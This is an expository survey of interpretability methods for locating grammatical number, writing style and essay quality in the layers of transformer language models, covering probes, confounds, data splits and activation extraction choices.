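# Locating linguistic and stylistic properties in the layers of a language model

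## What it means to locate a property in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and some researchers try to work out which of them carry which properties of the text. They usually report a location, for instance that a model encodes grammatical number in its early layers or writing style in layer 15. The meaning of such a claim depends on what the researchers measured, because "encodes" is used for at least four different findings.

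A researcher could look for three properties in a model that processes the short text *The letters from my aunt were, on the whole, rather dull.* The first is the plural number of *letters*, which belongs to one word and has a visible effect, since the verb has to be *were* even though the singular *aunt* is closer to it. The second is the author's style, which is harder to identify. The hedging (*on the whole*, *rather*) may be part of it, but no single word defines it and one sentence is hardly enough to establish it. The third is the quality of the writing, a judgement about the whole text on which two competent readers may differ.

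### From tokens to activations

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words where the word is common and often fragments where it is not. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give examples from Pythia-70m, a small open model: *goes* is one token, while *upholds* falls into *up* and *holds*. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 512 numbers in Pythia-70m and 768 in the base version of BERT, an older Google model that fills in masked words. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Leaving some rescaling aside, one token's stream after layer *l* is

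r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) is the output of a small feed-forward network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each token separately. Pythia-70m has six layers, base BERT twelve, GPT-3 ninety-six. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into probabilities for the missing or next token.

Only attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every token available to it, turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and adds up a vector from each of those tokens in proportion to its weight to produce the head output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the weights determine which tokens the information comes from, while other matrices determine what information moves. A head with most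 of its weight on *letters* may therefore carry over information about its plural number, its topic or something else. In models that write from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, while BERT's heads can also draw on later ones.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer, head or neuron. "Layer 15" therefore identifies an activation only if the token is also specified.

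Researchers look for a property in a language model by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations while the language model stays frozen. They can't read the property by inspecting the activations directly. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single entry in the stream need mean anything. A linear probe for grammatical number learns one weight for each entry of the activation, adds up the weighted entries and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of "plural".

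The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images, a probe halfway through 77%, and a probe on the last block 31%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea in language research to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors.

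### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a paper reports that a model encodes style in layer 15. It may mean any of the following.

1. Style is decodable there. A stated probe predicts it from layer-15 activations, on held-out texts, better than stated baselines.
2. Style is easiest to decode there. The same kind of probe, trained afresh on each layer, does best at layer 15, and by more than the scores vary from one training run to the next.
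3. Layer 15 computes it. What enters the layer lacks the property in this form, and what the layer adds supplies it. A good score after layer 15 cannot establish this, because the score could be just as good if layer 4 had done the work.
4. The model uses it from there. Later computation depends on the property as it stands at layer 15. Showing this takes an intervention: the researcher changes the activation during a run and checks whether the output changes as the property would predict.

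Researchers have evidence on all four for grammatical number, and the answers differ. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT sentences from Wikipedia with the verb masked, so the model had to choose between forms such as *goes* and *go*. They probed at the noun and at the masked verb. At the noun, a linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer, so no layer stood out as a peak. This included layer 0, where the vector depends on the word alone. At the masked verb, the probe found no information about number at layer 0, because the mask token is the same whichever verb it replaces. The score then rose over roughly the first seven layers until little uncertainty remained.

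Lasri and colleagues next erased the directions the probes relied on and measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb. Erasing number at the noun impaired this choice only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked verb impaired the choice only after layer 9. So in the last few layers, a probe still reads the noun's number almost perfectly from activations that the model no longer needs for this task.

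The transfer from noun to verb cannot be located in a single layer either. Blocking attention in any one layer had almost no effect. Blocking every token's attention to the noun over a range of layers lowered accuracy by up to about 40%, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Blocking only the direct link from verb to noun lowered it by about 10%, so much of the information evidently travelled through other words. Lasri and colleagues say they cannot tell exactly which layers passed it on. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that one of the routes in Pythia-70m is similarly indirect, running from the noun to the token right after it and then to the end of the prompt.

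*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses, this time in small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode nesting depth, distance in the nesting structure, and the identity of the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket destroyed it.

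A probe can also fail to locate a property because it succeeds at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, that scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, although the causal effect centred on layer 5. A probe confined to a single direction located the property somewhat better, as it was perfect at layer 5, but it was informative from layer 0 to layer 15.

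If an intervention at some place in the model changes the output, the model responds to that place. Showing that the model uses a property from there also requires knowing that the activation normally carries the property. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a component in Pythia-70m that pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs when they set it by hand. In ordinary runs on sentences such as *The men that the dog bites*, however, the component matched the number of *dog*, not the subject *men*, so the model was not relying on it for agreement with *men*.

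Grammatical number is easier to locate than style or quality because a checkable behaviour depends on it. Lasri and colleagues require a task that a model can solve only by using the property, and verb agreement is such a task for number. A looser equivalent for style is continuing a text in the same manner. It is hard to name a task for quality, because a model can predict the next word of a bad essay well without any estimate of the essay's quality.

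### Presence and accessibility

Decodability looks like the most modest of the four claims. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that as a claim about information it is close to empty. They treat a probe as an instrument for estimating mutual information, the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about a property T:

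I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy can never fall below it. Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, which goes against a widespread preference for simple ones.

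Their argument then turns on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing can lose information about T but cannot create it. The states of all the tokens at one layer are a function of the states at the layer before. Across the whole text, therefore, information about the input can only stay level or fall with depth. Pimentel and colleagues add one assumption, that no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case one could in principle run BERT backwards and recover the sentence S, and the inequality closes from both sides:

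I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The activations contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure that same amount at every layer where the assumption holds. This amount reflects how far a sentence determines its syntax, which is a fact about the language, so measuring it would reveal nothing about BERT.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption for left-to-right models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows that, under standard random initialisation and training, different prompts yield different last-token vectors with probability one. They also made about five billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts, in models that included GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and found no two identical vectors at any layer. Their algorithm takes the states of all tokens at a single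 layer and rebuilds the text from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, run through GPT-2 Small. Recovery has a single correct answer, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also notes, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

The proof also covers untrained models. A transformer with random weights has learned no English, but it still retains all the information in an essay that is relevant to the essay's quality. If "the model encodes quality" means only that this information is present, the claim is true even before training, and no experiment is needed to show it.

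Researchers want to know how hard the property is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph helps a person decide whether to run. Likewise, in their ResNet-50 experiment, no layer could add information about the input image, yet the probes' error fell from 99% to 31% because the layers rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can separate.

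Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that the distinction matters in practice. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT and once from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory BERT cannot do worse, since its activations determine the word. But it did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 4.2%. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the probes having too few training examples to learn how to extract the information in the activations. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not attempt one.

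One workable answer is to restrict the probe to a stated family. Lasri and colleagues measured V-information, which replaces the true uncertainties in the formula above with the best that a family of probes, V, can achieve. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures what a linear probe can extract, which can rise with depth because the data-processing inequality no longer applies. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses only linear probes for a similar reason, since a more powerful probe can reconstruct what the activations do not make explicit. It also uses a control task with shuffled labels to catch probes that succeed for the wrong reasons. Using the strongest probe is sound for estimating how much information exists, but it pushes results towards the same value at every layer, which makes it harder to tell where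 a property sits.

A property can become more or less accessible from one layer to the next. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the input token easily in the earliest layers, less well in the middle, better again later, and worse near the end. Given the results of Nikolaou and colleagues, the dip in the middle is poor evidence that the model has lost the token's identity. We should not expect every property to become steadily more accessible, as the categories did in ResNet-50, because that network had learned to output those categories.

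The inequality applies to the states of all tokens together. A single token's vector can gain information because attention brings it in from other tokens. *Deer* has the same form in the singular and plural, so its vector starts out identical in *one deer* and *two deer* and can differ only after an attention head has brought in information from the preceding word. The masked verb in BERT also gains information this way. A rising curve at one token may therefore reflect the arrival of information, its rearrangement into a readable form, or both. The choice of token matters a good deal for a property of a whole text, because in a left-to-right model the vector at *letters* can contain no information from the later words *rather dull*.

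### What the residual stream carries forward

Each layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, so the stream at layer 20 is a running total:

r(20) = r(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(20) + m(20)]

Elhage and colleagues observe that information, once added, persists unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by writing out the negative of their input. If nothing deletes a property that layer 3 wrote, a probe can still find it at layer 20, even if no layer in between contributed to it. The probe's success therefore shows only that something at or before layer 20 supplied the property. For the noun in BERT, the source was the word's own starting vector.

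Comparing layer 20 with layer 19 narrows down the location, but a jump in the probe's score is still ambiguous, because layer 20 may have produced the property or removed other material that interfered with the probe. A researcher can also examine the layer's own contribution, a(20) + m(20), separately from the total. Solinsky and Pakhomov use the separate attention and MLP contributions because the stream mixes material from every earlier part of the model, and they warn that the "hidden states" returned by common software libraries are the totals. Even a layer's own contribution may contain a property copied from elsewhere. For example, if a head at layer 20 copies the plural from *letters* into the stream of a later word, it has moved information that the starting vector of *letters* already contained.

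## Choosing texts and labels that isolate the property

A probe learns to use whatever in the activations predicts the label. The activations retain almost everything about the text, so the probe may use the topic, length, genre or language, or some trace of the collection the text came from. If one of these varies with the property, the probe can score well without detecting the property. Statisticians call such a variable a confound.

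A researcher might look for style by comparing two newspaper columnists, one who writes about football and one who writes about gardening. Suppose a probe can distinguish their columns with 98% accuracy and does best at layer 12. Words like *penalty* and *compost* would be enough for that score, and so would typography, if one paper prints curly quotation marks and the other straight ones. Layer 12 might therefore be where the topic, rather than the style, is easiest for the probe to detect.

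The same mistake can happen with quality. Suppose final-year pupils at a school write about a novel and first-year pupils write about their holidays. The older pupils write longer essays, and a more generous teacher marks them. A probe could predict the marks quite well from essay length or mentions of the novel. The label is also a judgement. If the generous teacher likes long words, a probe trained on those marks learns to detect long words, however carefully the researcher picks the essays.

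### Why held-out texts may not expose a confound

Testing on new texts is no protection if the new texts share the confound. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much this can matter. They used English translations of the Bible, in which the same verses exist in several wordings, and treated the translation as the style. This let them set how much content the styles had in common:

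α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here C is the passage, S is the translation, and I and H again stand for mutual information and uncertainty. At α = 0, each translation supplies different passages, so the passage identifies the translation. At α = 1, every translation supplies the same passages, so the passage gives no information about the translation.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, to tell two translations apart. The version trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data with the same arrangement but only 55.3% at α = 1, where guessing gives 50%. The version trained at α = 1 scored between 85.9% and 88.6% on every arrangement. After training with partial overlap, at α = 0.4, accuracy was 91.5% on matching data and fell only to 75.5% when content no longer helped. Ranking the models by their scores on matching data would therefore put the worst classifier of style first.

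Liu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, and with full overlap the training also removed most of the content from the classifier's internal vectors. Training a probe on a frozen model leaves the content in the activations, so the probe can use it whenever the content predicts the label.

*Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) surveys this research and concludes that no feature can be assumed to carry style without topic, including the frequencies of function words like *the* and *of*. In a study of two Greek newspaper writers, the frequencies of four out of ten common function words varied with the topic, and the writer with the longer sentences in articles on culture had the shorter ones in articles on politics. Genre can matter more than topic. When 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres, a classifier identified the writer 94% of the time when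 the topic was new to it and 82% of the time when the genre was.

### Matching topic and length

One remedy for a confound is to choose texts so that it has the same distribution for every label. Length is the easiest to match, either by cutting all passages to the same number of tokens or by pairing texts of similar length. Cutting is risky in studies of quality because it removes the endings of long essays, which may have affected their marks.

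Topic is harder to control because topic labels are coarse. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) point out that a collection may list restaurants and cooking as separate topics although the texts have much in common. They check for this with a classifier that masks the most frequent words and uses only content words to decide whether two texts share an author. If it does well on a test meant to exclude topic cues, the test still contains them. Wang reports that this classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on samples from a fan-fiction benchmark whose test topics never occurred in training. AUC is the probability that a same-author pair scores higher than a different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance. Researchers can run a similar check before extracting any activations to train probes.

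Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, used a finer control for topic. They trained RoBERTa to produce vectors that are closer together for comments by the same Reddit user than for comments by different users. Without the control, the comments by different users could come from anywhere in the data. With it, both comments in a different-author pair came from the same conversation, while about three quarters of same-author pairs spanned two conversations, so a shared topic no longer indicated a shared author.

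The uncontrolled model had an AUC of 0.79 on random pairs, but 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from a single conversation. The controlled model scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the same two tests. Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether the models matched sentences by style or by content. Given an informal sentence, for example, the model had to match it with either an informal sentence about something else or a formal paraphrase. Before this training, RoBERTa chose the sentence in the same style 5% of the time. In the better of two training setups, it did so 24% of the time without the control and 42% with it. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model matched by content more often than by style.

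Some content still identifies the author. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one comment in a conversation mentions *my husband* and another *my wife*, they probably come from different people, whatever their style. The method also requires conversations, which novels and essays don't provide. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* warns that a representation that predicts authors well does not necessarily capture style, although the paper's experiments did find sensitivity to style.

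Researchers can also mask the content words in the texts. In Wang's survey, masking often helped simple word-count models on new topics, but fixed masks mostly harmed learned representations. Masking hides a writer's choice between synonyms, which is surely part of style. A text full of placeholders is also an odd input for a language model.

### Minimal pairs and degraded texts

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only in the property being studied, such as *The letter was dull* and *The letters were dull*. Both texts then have the same topic, author and genre. For style, the nearest equivalents are parallel translations and paraphrases. Kulumba and colleagues used a related method, matched passages, in an intervention experiment.

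Minimal pairs are imperfect because an edit rarely changes just one thing. The plural sentence above also has a different verb, and a probe on a later token could rely on the verb. Wegmann and colleagues inspected pairs of simple and complex sentences on which training had changed the model's answer. Most of the pairs were ambiguous, and the problems included stray spelling mistakes and differences in punctuation. If a language model writes the paraphrases, the label also reflects that model's habits of phrasing.

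To isolate quality, a researcher can take good essays and damage them in one respect, for example by shuffling the paragraphs or adding grammatical errors. Huang and colleagues used such degraded essays. The damaged essay keeps its topic and author, and the label no longer depends on a rater. However, the probe may learn to detect the damage, such as an abrupt join between two paragraphs, which an ordinary weak essay may not contain. Success on shuffled essays also does not show that the probe can recognise a poor argument. Testing the same probe on naturally weak essays would show how well it generalises.

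### A surface cue in syntactic probes

Controlled sentences are also useful for finding a confound in a probe that researchers have already trained. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, did this for probes that recover the syntactic tree of a sentence, the set of links that connects each word to the word it depends on. Such a probe learns a matrix B that turns the activations h of two words into a distance:

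d(i, j) = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

Training adjusts B until this distance approximates the number of links between the two words in the tree. An algorithm then connects all the words of a new sentence so that the total distance is as small as possible, and the researcher counts how many of the true links it recovers.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained two versions of this probe on 11,827 sentences of web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes were biased towards linking words that stand near each other in the sentence.

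They first showed this on ordinary sentences, where accuracy fell as the two linked words stood further apart. To check whether distance was a stand-in for something else, they trained a second model to predict which links the probe would find. Distance and depth in the tree were the best predictors, while the predictability of the words mattered little. They then varied distance on its own by inserting adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, they placed a competing noun next to the verb. In sentences like *The keys to the cabinet are big*, the probe tended to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*, which gives a wrong tree.

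A likely cause is the training text, where most links join adjacent words. The usual test sentences come from the same collection and have the same skew, so an average score hides the problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues add that the probe may not be the only cause, because the language models may also represent distant links less faithfully. The probes did far better than a baseline that linked words by distance alone, so they had learned more than distance.

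### Holding out whole prompts, authors and corpora

Researchers can match texts only on confounds they have thought of. Holding out an entire source can reveal others, because a probe that relies on anything peculiar to its training sources should score lower on a new one.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, applied this test to language learners' proficiency, a property close to writing quality. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages: Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. Each essay has a level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, and they merged the top two levels. They ran the essays through seven embedding models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, each of which turns a text into a single vector. They trained five kinds of probe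 on every fifth layer. Linear regression treats the levels as equal steps along a line, ordinal regression allows unequal steps, and logistic regression treats each level as a separate class. The other two were small neural networks, one predicting a number and one a class. The baseline used only three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

They scored the predictions by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between two sets of ordered scores:

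QWK = 1 − Σ w(i, j) O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) E(i, j), with w(i, j) = (i − j)²

O(i, j) is the number of essays with true level i and predicted level j, and E(i, j) is the number expected by chance, given how often each level occurs. The squared weights penalise large errors more than small ones. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Mean QWK | Test essays from the same mixture | Test essays from an unseen corpus |
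|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

In the first condition they held out a random fifth of the mixed essays for testing. In the second they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each corpus. The probes' mean score was about 35% lower in the second condition, where the activations were, on average, barely more useful than three crude measurements. Some individual probes did better, and the highest score on unseen corpora was 0.520, at that probe's best layer.

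A probe could predict an essay's proficiency level in these corpora in many ways without measuring proficiency. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 essays are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that only detects Italian can guess the level well. In one of the English corpora, 373 of 488 essays are at B2 or above. The labels also come from different sources. In one corpus they are averages of three raters' scores, in another they are converted from a crowd's pairwise rankings, and in a third they are the level of the course the student attended.

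Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of the corpora, such as topic, language, task and rating method, rather than a proficiency that transfers between corpora. The experiment can't separate these causes. For five of the nine corpora, holding out the corpus also removed its language from the training data, so part of the fall in QWK may be a failure to transfer between languages. Part may also come from the measure, because when a corpus covers a narrow range of levels, chance disagreement is small and the same errors produce a lower QWK. The baseline's QWK also fell, which fits that explanation.

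The layer profile, the curve of scores from the first layer to the last, changed too. On the mixed essays, the middle layers of the larger models did best. On unseen corpora, the scores fluctuated irregularly, and the best model and the best kind of probe changed from layer to layer. The middle-layer peak was therefore at least partly a product of the mixture, and is not good evidence on its own that proficiency is easiest to read in those layers. In Qwen3-4B, linear regression failed badly on unseen corpora after about layer 25, with many predictions falling outside the scale. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the model's representation of proficiency becomes non-linear around that point. But linear regression retained some accuracy on the mixed essays at the same depth, so the evidence fits the narrower reading that the later layers lack a linear direction that carries over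 between corpora.

Holding out authors or prompts is a milder test than holding out a corpus. New authors remove personal habits from the comparison, but they may share a topic, school and rater with the training authors. New prompts remove the topic but often leave the population of writers unchanged. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan make this point about Chi and colleagues, whose essay-scoring probes reached a QWK of about 0.67 on held-out prompts, all answered by similar groups of American students. All of these splits only lower the score of a probe that has learned a shortcut, and don't stop it from learning one during training.

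### Choosing the split before training

Researchers often cut long texts into passages to get more examples. If they then assign the passages to training and test sets at random, almost every book ends up in both. A probe for authorship can then identify the author by recognising the book from its characters' names, its setting or the formatting of the digital edition, without learning anything about the author's style.

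The effect can be very large. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026) measured it in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, using images of 715 handwritten pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts. They trained the same kind of network to identify the type of script, and it was right on 97% of pages when they split the pages at random but on 54% when they kept all of a manuscript's pages on the same side of the split. They suspected that the network was using the page background, but a gap of 34 to 42 percentage points remained after they reduced the images to ink and blank, so removing that cue did not make the random split reliable.

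Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, found the same kind of leak in text. They trained several classifiers to identify the author of single sentences from 81 novels by 27 authors, and held out one whole novel by each author. Every method did better on new sentences from the training novels than on sentences from the held-out ones, so part of what the classifiers had learned was specific to the training novels. The two largest models still scored about 6.5 times chance on the held-out novels, so part of what they had learned carried over.

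To avoid the leak, the researcher assigns whole source texts to the training, validation and test sets before cutting them into passages, as *CHiPS* (2026) does for Romanian texts. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) likewise keeps all passages from one book in the same set. *CHiPS* also makes every tuning decision without the test set, which it uses once at the end. In a layer study, tuning decisions include picking the best layer.

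The claim being tested determines which unit to keep whole, either entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If the label is the author, the test needs new books by the same authors. If the label is a genre, a register or a grade, the test needs new authors, because otherwise the probe can identify a writer and predict that writer's usual label. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (2024) follows this reasoning for several of its literary datasets, keeping authors whole in some and works in others. Testing a claim about quality in general also requires new prompts and raters, and preferably a new corpus.

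Even a careful split controls only what the probe has seen, and the test books may still have been in the language model's own training data. Hicke and Mimno prompted Llama-3-8B, before any fine-tuning, to name the author of each excerpt, and it was right for 33% of all excerpts and 88% of those by Dickens. Recent or unpublished texts are safer for testing style, since a model may identify a famous passage from its training data.

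## Extracting the activations

After choosing and splitting the texts, the researcher runs each one through the frozen model and records activations. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer computes about 65 million stream values for a 500-token essay, not counting heads and neurons. A probe trained on a few hundred essays can't use that many values well, so the researcher usually reduces each text to one vector per layer. To do this, the researcher chooses a component of the model, a single token or an average over tokens, a prompt to put around the text, and a scale for the numbers. Any of these choices can change which layer gives the highest probe score.

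### Residual stream, head output or neuron

Most researchers record the residual stream, because it contains everything that later layers can use. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a probe can detect a property long after the layer that supplied it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, a 2026 study of pain and pleasure in a language model's decisions, therefore recorded four vectors at each layer: the stream entering it, the attention output, the MLP output and the stream leaving it. Comparing the attention and MLP outputs helps to distinguish between information that attention has moved and information that the MLP has transformed.

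The layer profile can change considerably depending on which component the activations come from. According to *Echoes of BERT* (2025), a word's identity is much harder to read from attention outputs in the middle layers than from the residual stream. This is expected because the stream still contains the word's starting vector, while attention brings in information from other words. The component doesn't always matter, though. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), probes for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, did best in the middle layers whether they used attention heads, MLP outputs or the residual stream.

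Some researchers look for single coordinates instead of whole vectors. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) ranks the coordinates of two small models by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two categories' means divided by their standard deviation. This locates a property very precisely, but it can miss one spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates. One of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, also has 2,048 coordinates in each of 16 layers, so some of the 32,768 values of *d* will be large by chance. Neurons inside the MLP are better candidates for this kind of search than coordinates of the stream, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change the model's behaviour.

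### Last token or mean over tokens

For a property of a whole text, researchers usually take either the vector at the last token or the mean over all *T* tokens:

mean(l) = (1/T) Σ h(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the activation of token *t* at layer *l*. The last-token activation and the mean over tokens differ from layer 0 onwards. In *The letters from my aunt were, on the whole, rather dull.*, the last token is the full stop, and its vector at layer 0 is essentially the same as that of any other full stop. On texts that all end this way, a last-token probe for style therefore starts at chance, like the probe at BERT's masked verb, and improves only once attention brings in information from the other words. The mean at layer 0 already includes the vectors of *rather*, *whole* and the rest, so if such words mark the style, the probe can succeed before the model has processed any context. *Language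 models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses the mean at layer 0 as a baseline for this reason. The same property can thus seem to sit early in the model when the probe uses the mean, and in the middle when it uses the last token.

In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Averaging over all tokens combines it with vectors that reflect only the first few words. An early word can influence nearly every vector in the average, but a late word can influence only a few, so the mean probably gives extra weight to the opening. This matters when measuring quality, for example if an essay's conclusion contradicts its argument.

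The last token also has a drawback, because training prepares its state for predicting the next token, not for summarising a sentence (*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, 2026). Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, report that left-to-right models shift with depth from processing context to forming a prediction. In the late layers, the vector at a full stop may therefore carry more information about how the next sentence begins than about the text so far. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the last token is sensitive to punctuation and position. That paper got better results from the mean, but it studied the language of the text, which nearly every token reveals.

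In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared averaging over tokens with using the last token, layer by layer. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in tweets and Reddit comments. With a simple probe based on the difference between the two classes' means, both methods had an AUC of about 0.60 to 0.65 in the early layers. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better, reaching about 0.8. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes context available earlier, while the last token needs more layers to accumulate it. In later layers, averaging may do worse because it includes many tokens that carry little information about whether the question is rhetorical. They compressed every vector to 64 dimensions before training the probes, so the gap might differ with full vectors.

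The texts in that experiment averaged only 39 and 59 tokens. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining tokens in three left-to-right models, using passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens. Averaged over 17 concepts, the AUC was 0.764 for the last token and 0.780 for the best method, which averages over windows of text. The gap was 0.042 to 0.113 for concepts of medium difficulty. Academic tone scored above 0.90 with every method, while hedging stayed near chance. The choice of texts may explain part of this difference. Agarwal made the negative examples for hedging by removing the hedges from the same passages, but took those for academic tone from different sources, which a probe might recognise by their subject matter.

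The effect on location is clearest in BERT-style models. They place a special token, CLS, at the start of each text, and researchers often use its vector as a summary of the text. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 25 mostly small models and 13 datasets. Scores peaked in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs that used the mean, but late in 66.8% of runs that used CLS. Like the full stop, CLS starts out the same for every text. The mix of tasks, which also affected where scores peaked, may differ between the two sets of runs.

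The method of combining tokens can distort comparisons between kinds of model. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) measured where the main directions of the activations change most sharply. This happened about 56% of the way through the layers in BERT-style embedding models and about 89% of the way through in left-to-right ones. But they combined tokens by each model's recommended method where it had one, so the difference may come partly from the method rather than the architecture.

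A probe has to be trained and tested on the same kind of vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then used them to score every token of a text and kept the highest score. In every case, this did worse than scoring only the last token.

### A word and its surroundings

For a property of a single word, the obvious choice is the vector at that word, averaged over its tokens if it has several. The researcher still has to choose the surrounding text. *Where meaning lives* tested how much this choice matters, using five BERT-style models with 24 layers each and five left-to-right models with 24 to 64 layers (Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B).

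The probes predicted 58 psycholinguistic features, mostly human ratings of words or measures of how people respond to them. They included how pleasant or concrete a word is, how early people learn it, how strongly it evokes a smell, and how fast people recognise it. Word frequency came from text collections. From a pool of 9,966 English words, each probe used a random sample of 4,000. The paper obtained the vectors in three ways:

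- isolated, with the word as the entire input;
- template, with the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?";
- averaged, with the word in 50 sentences from web text and the mean taken over the 50 vectors.

Averaging activations across sentences is useful because a vector from one sentence largely reflects that sentence. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) found that differences between contexts of the same token account for 79–91% of the variance in activations across 14 models, and broad categories for only 4–12%.

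The probes were ridge regressions, which are linear and penalise large weights. Selectivity was their R², the share of variance explained, on held-out words minus their R² with shuffled ratings. Adding context raised selectivity for every feature and raised the median by 0.112. The averaged method did better than the template, though the paper describes the template as good enough for large studies.

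The layer profile changed too. Isolated words gave sharper and later peaks, while words in context gave flatter curves that stayed at 80–90% of the maximum through much of the network. The paper doesn't express the shift as a number of layers. It does report that changing the extraction method made about as much difference as changing the model or architecture. The scores for four of the models show where some of this comes from:

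| Mean selectivity | Input layer, isolated | Input layer, averaged | Best layer, isolated | Best layer, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

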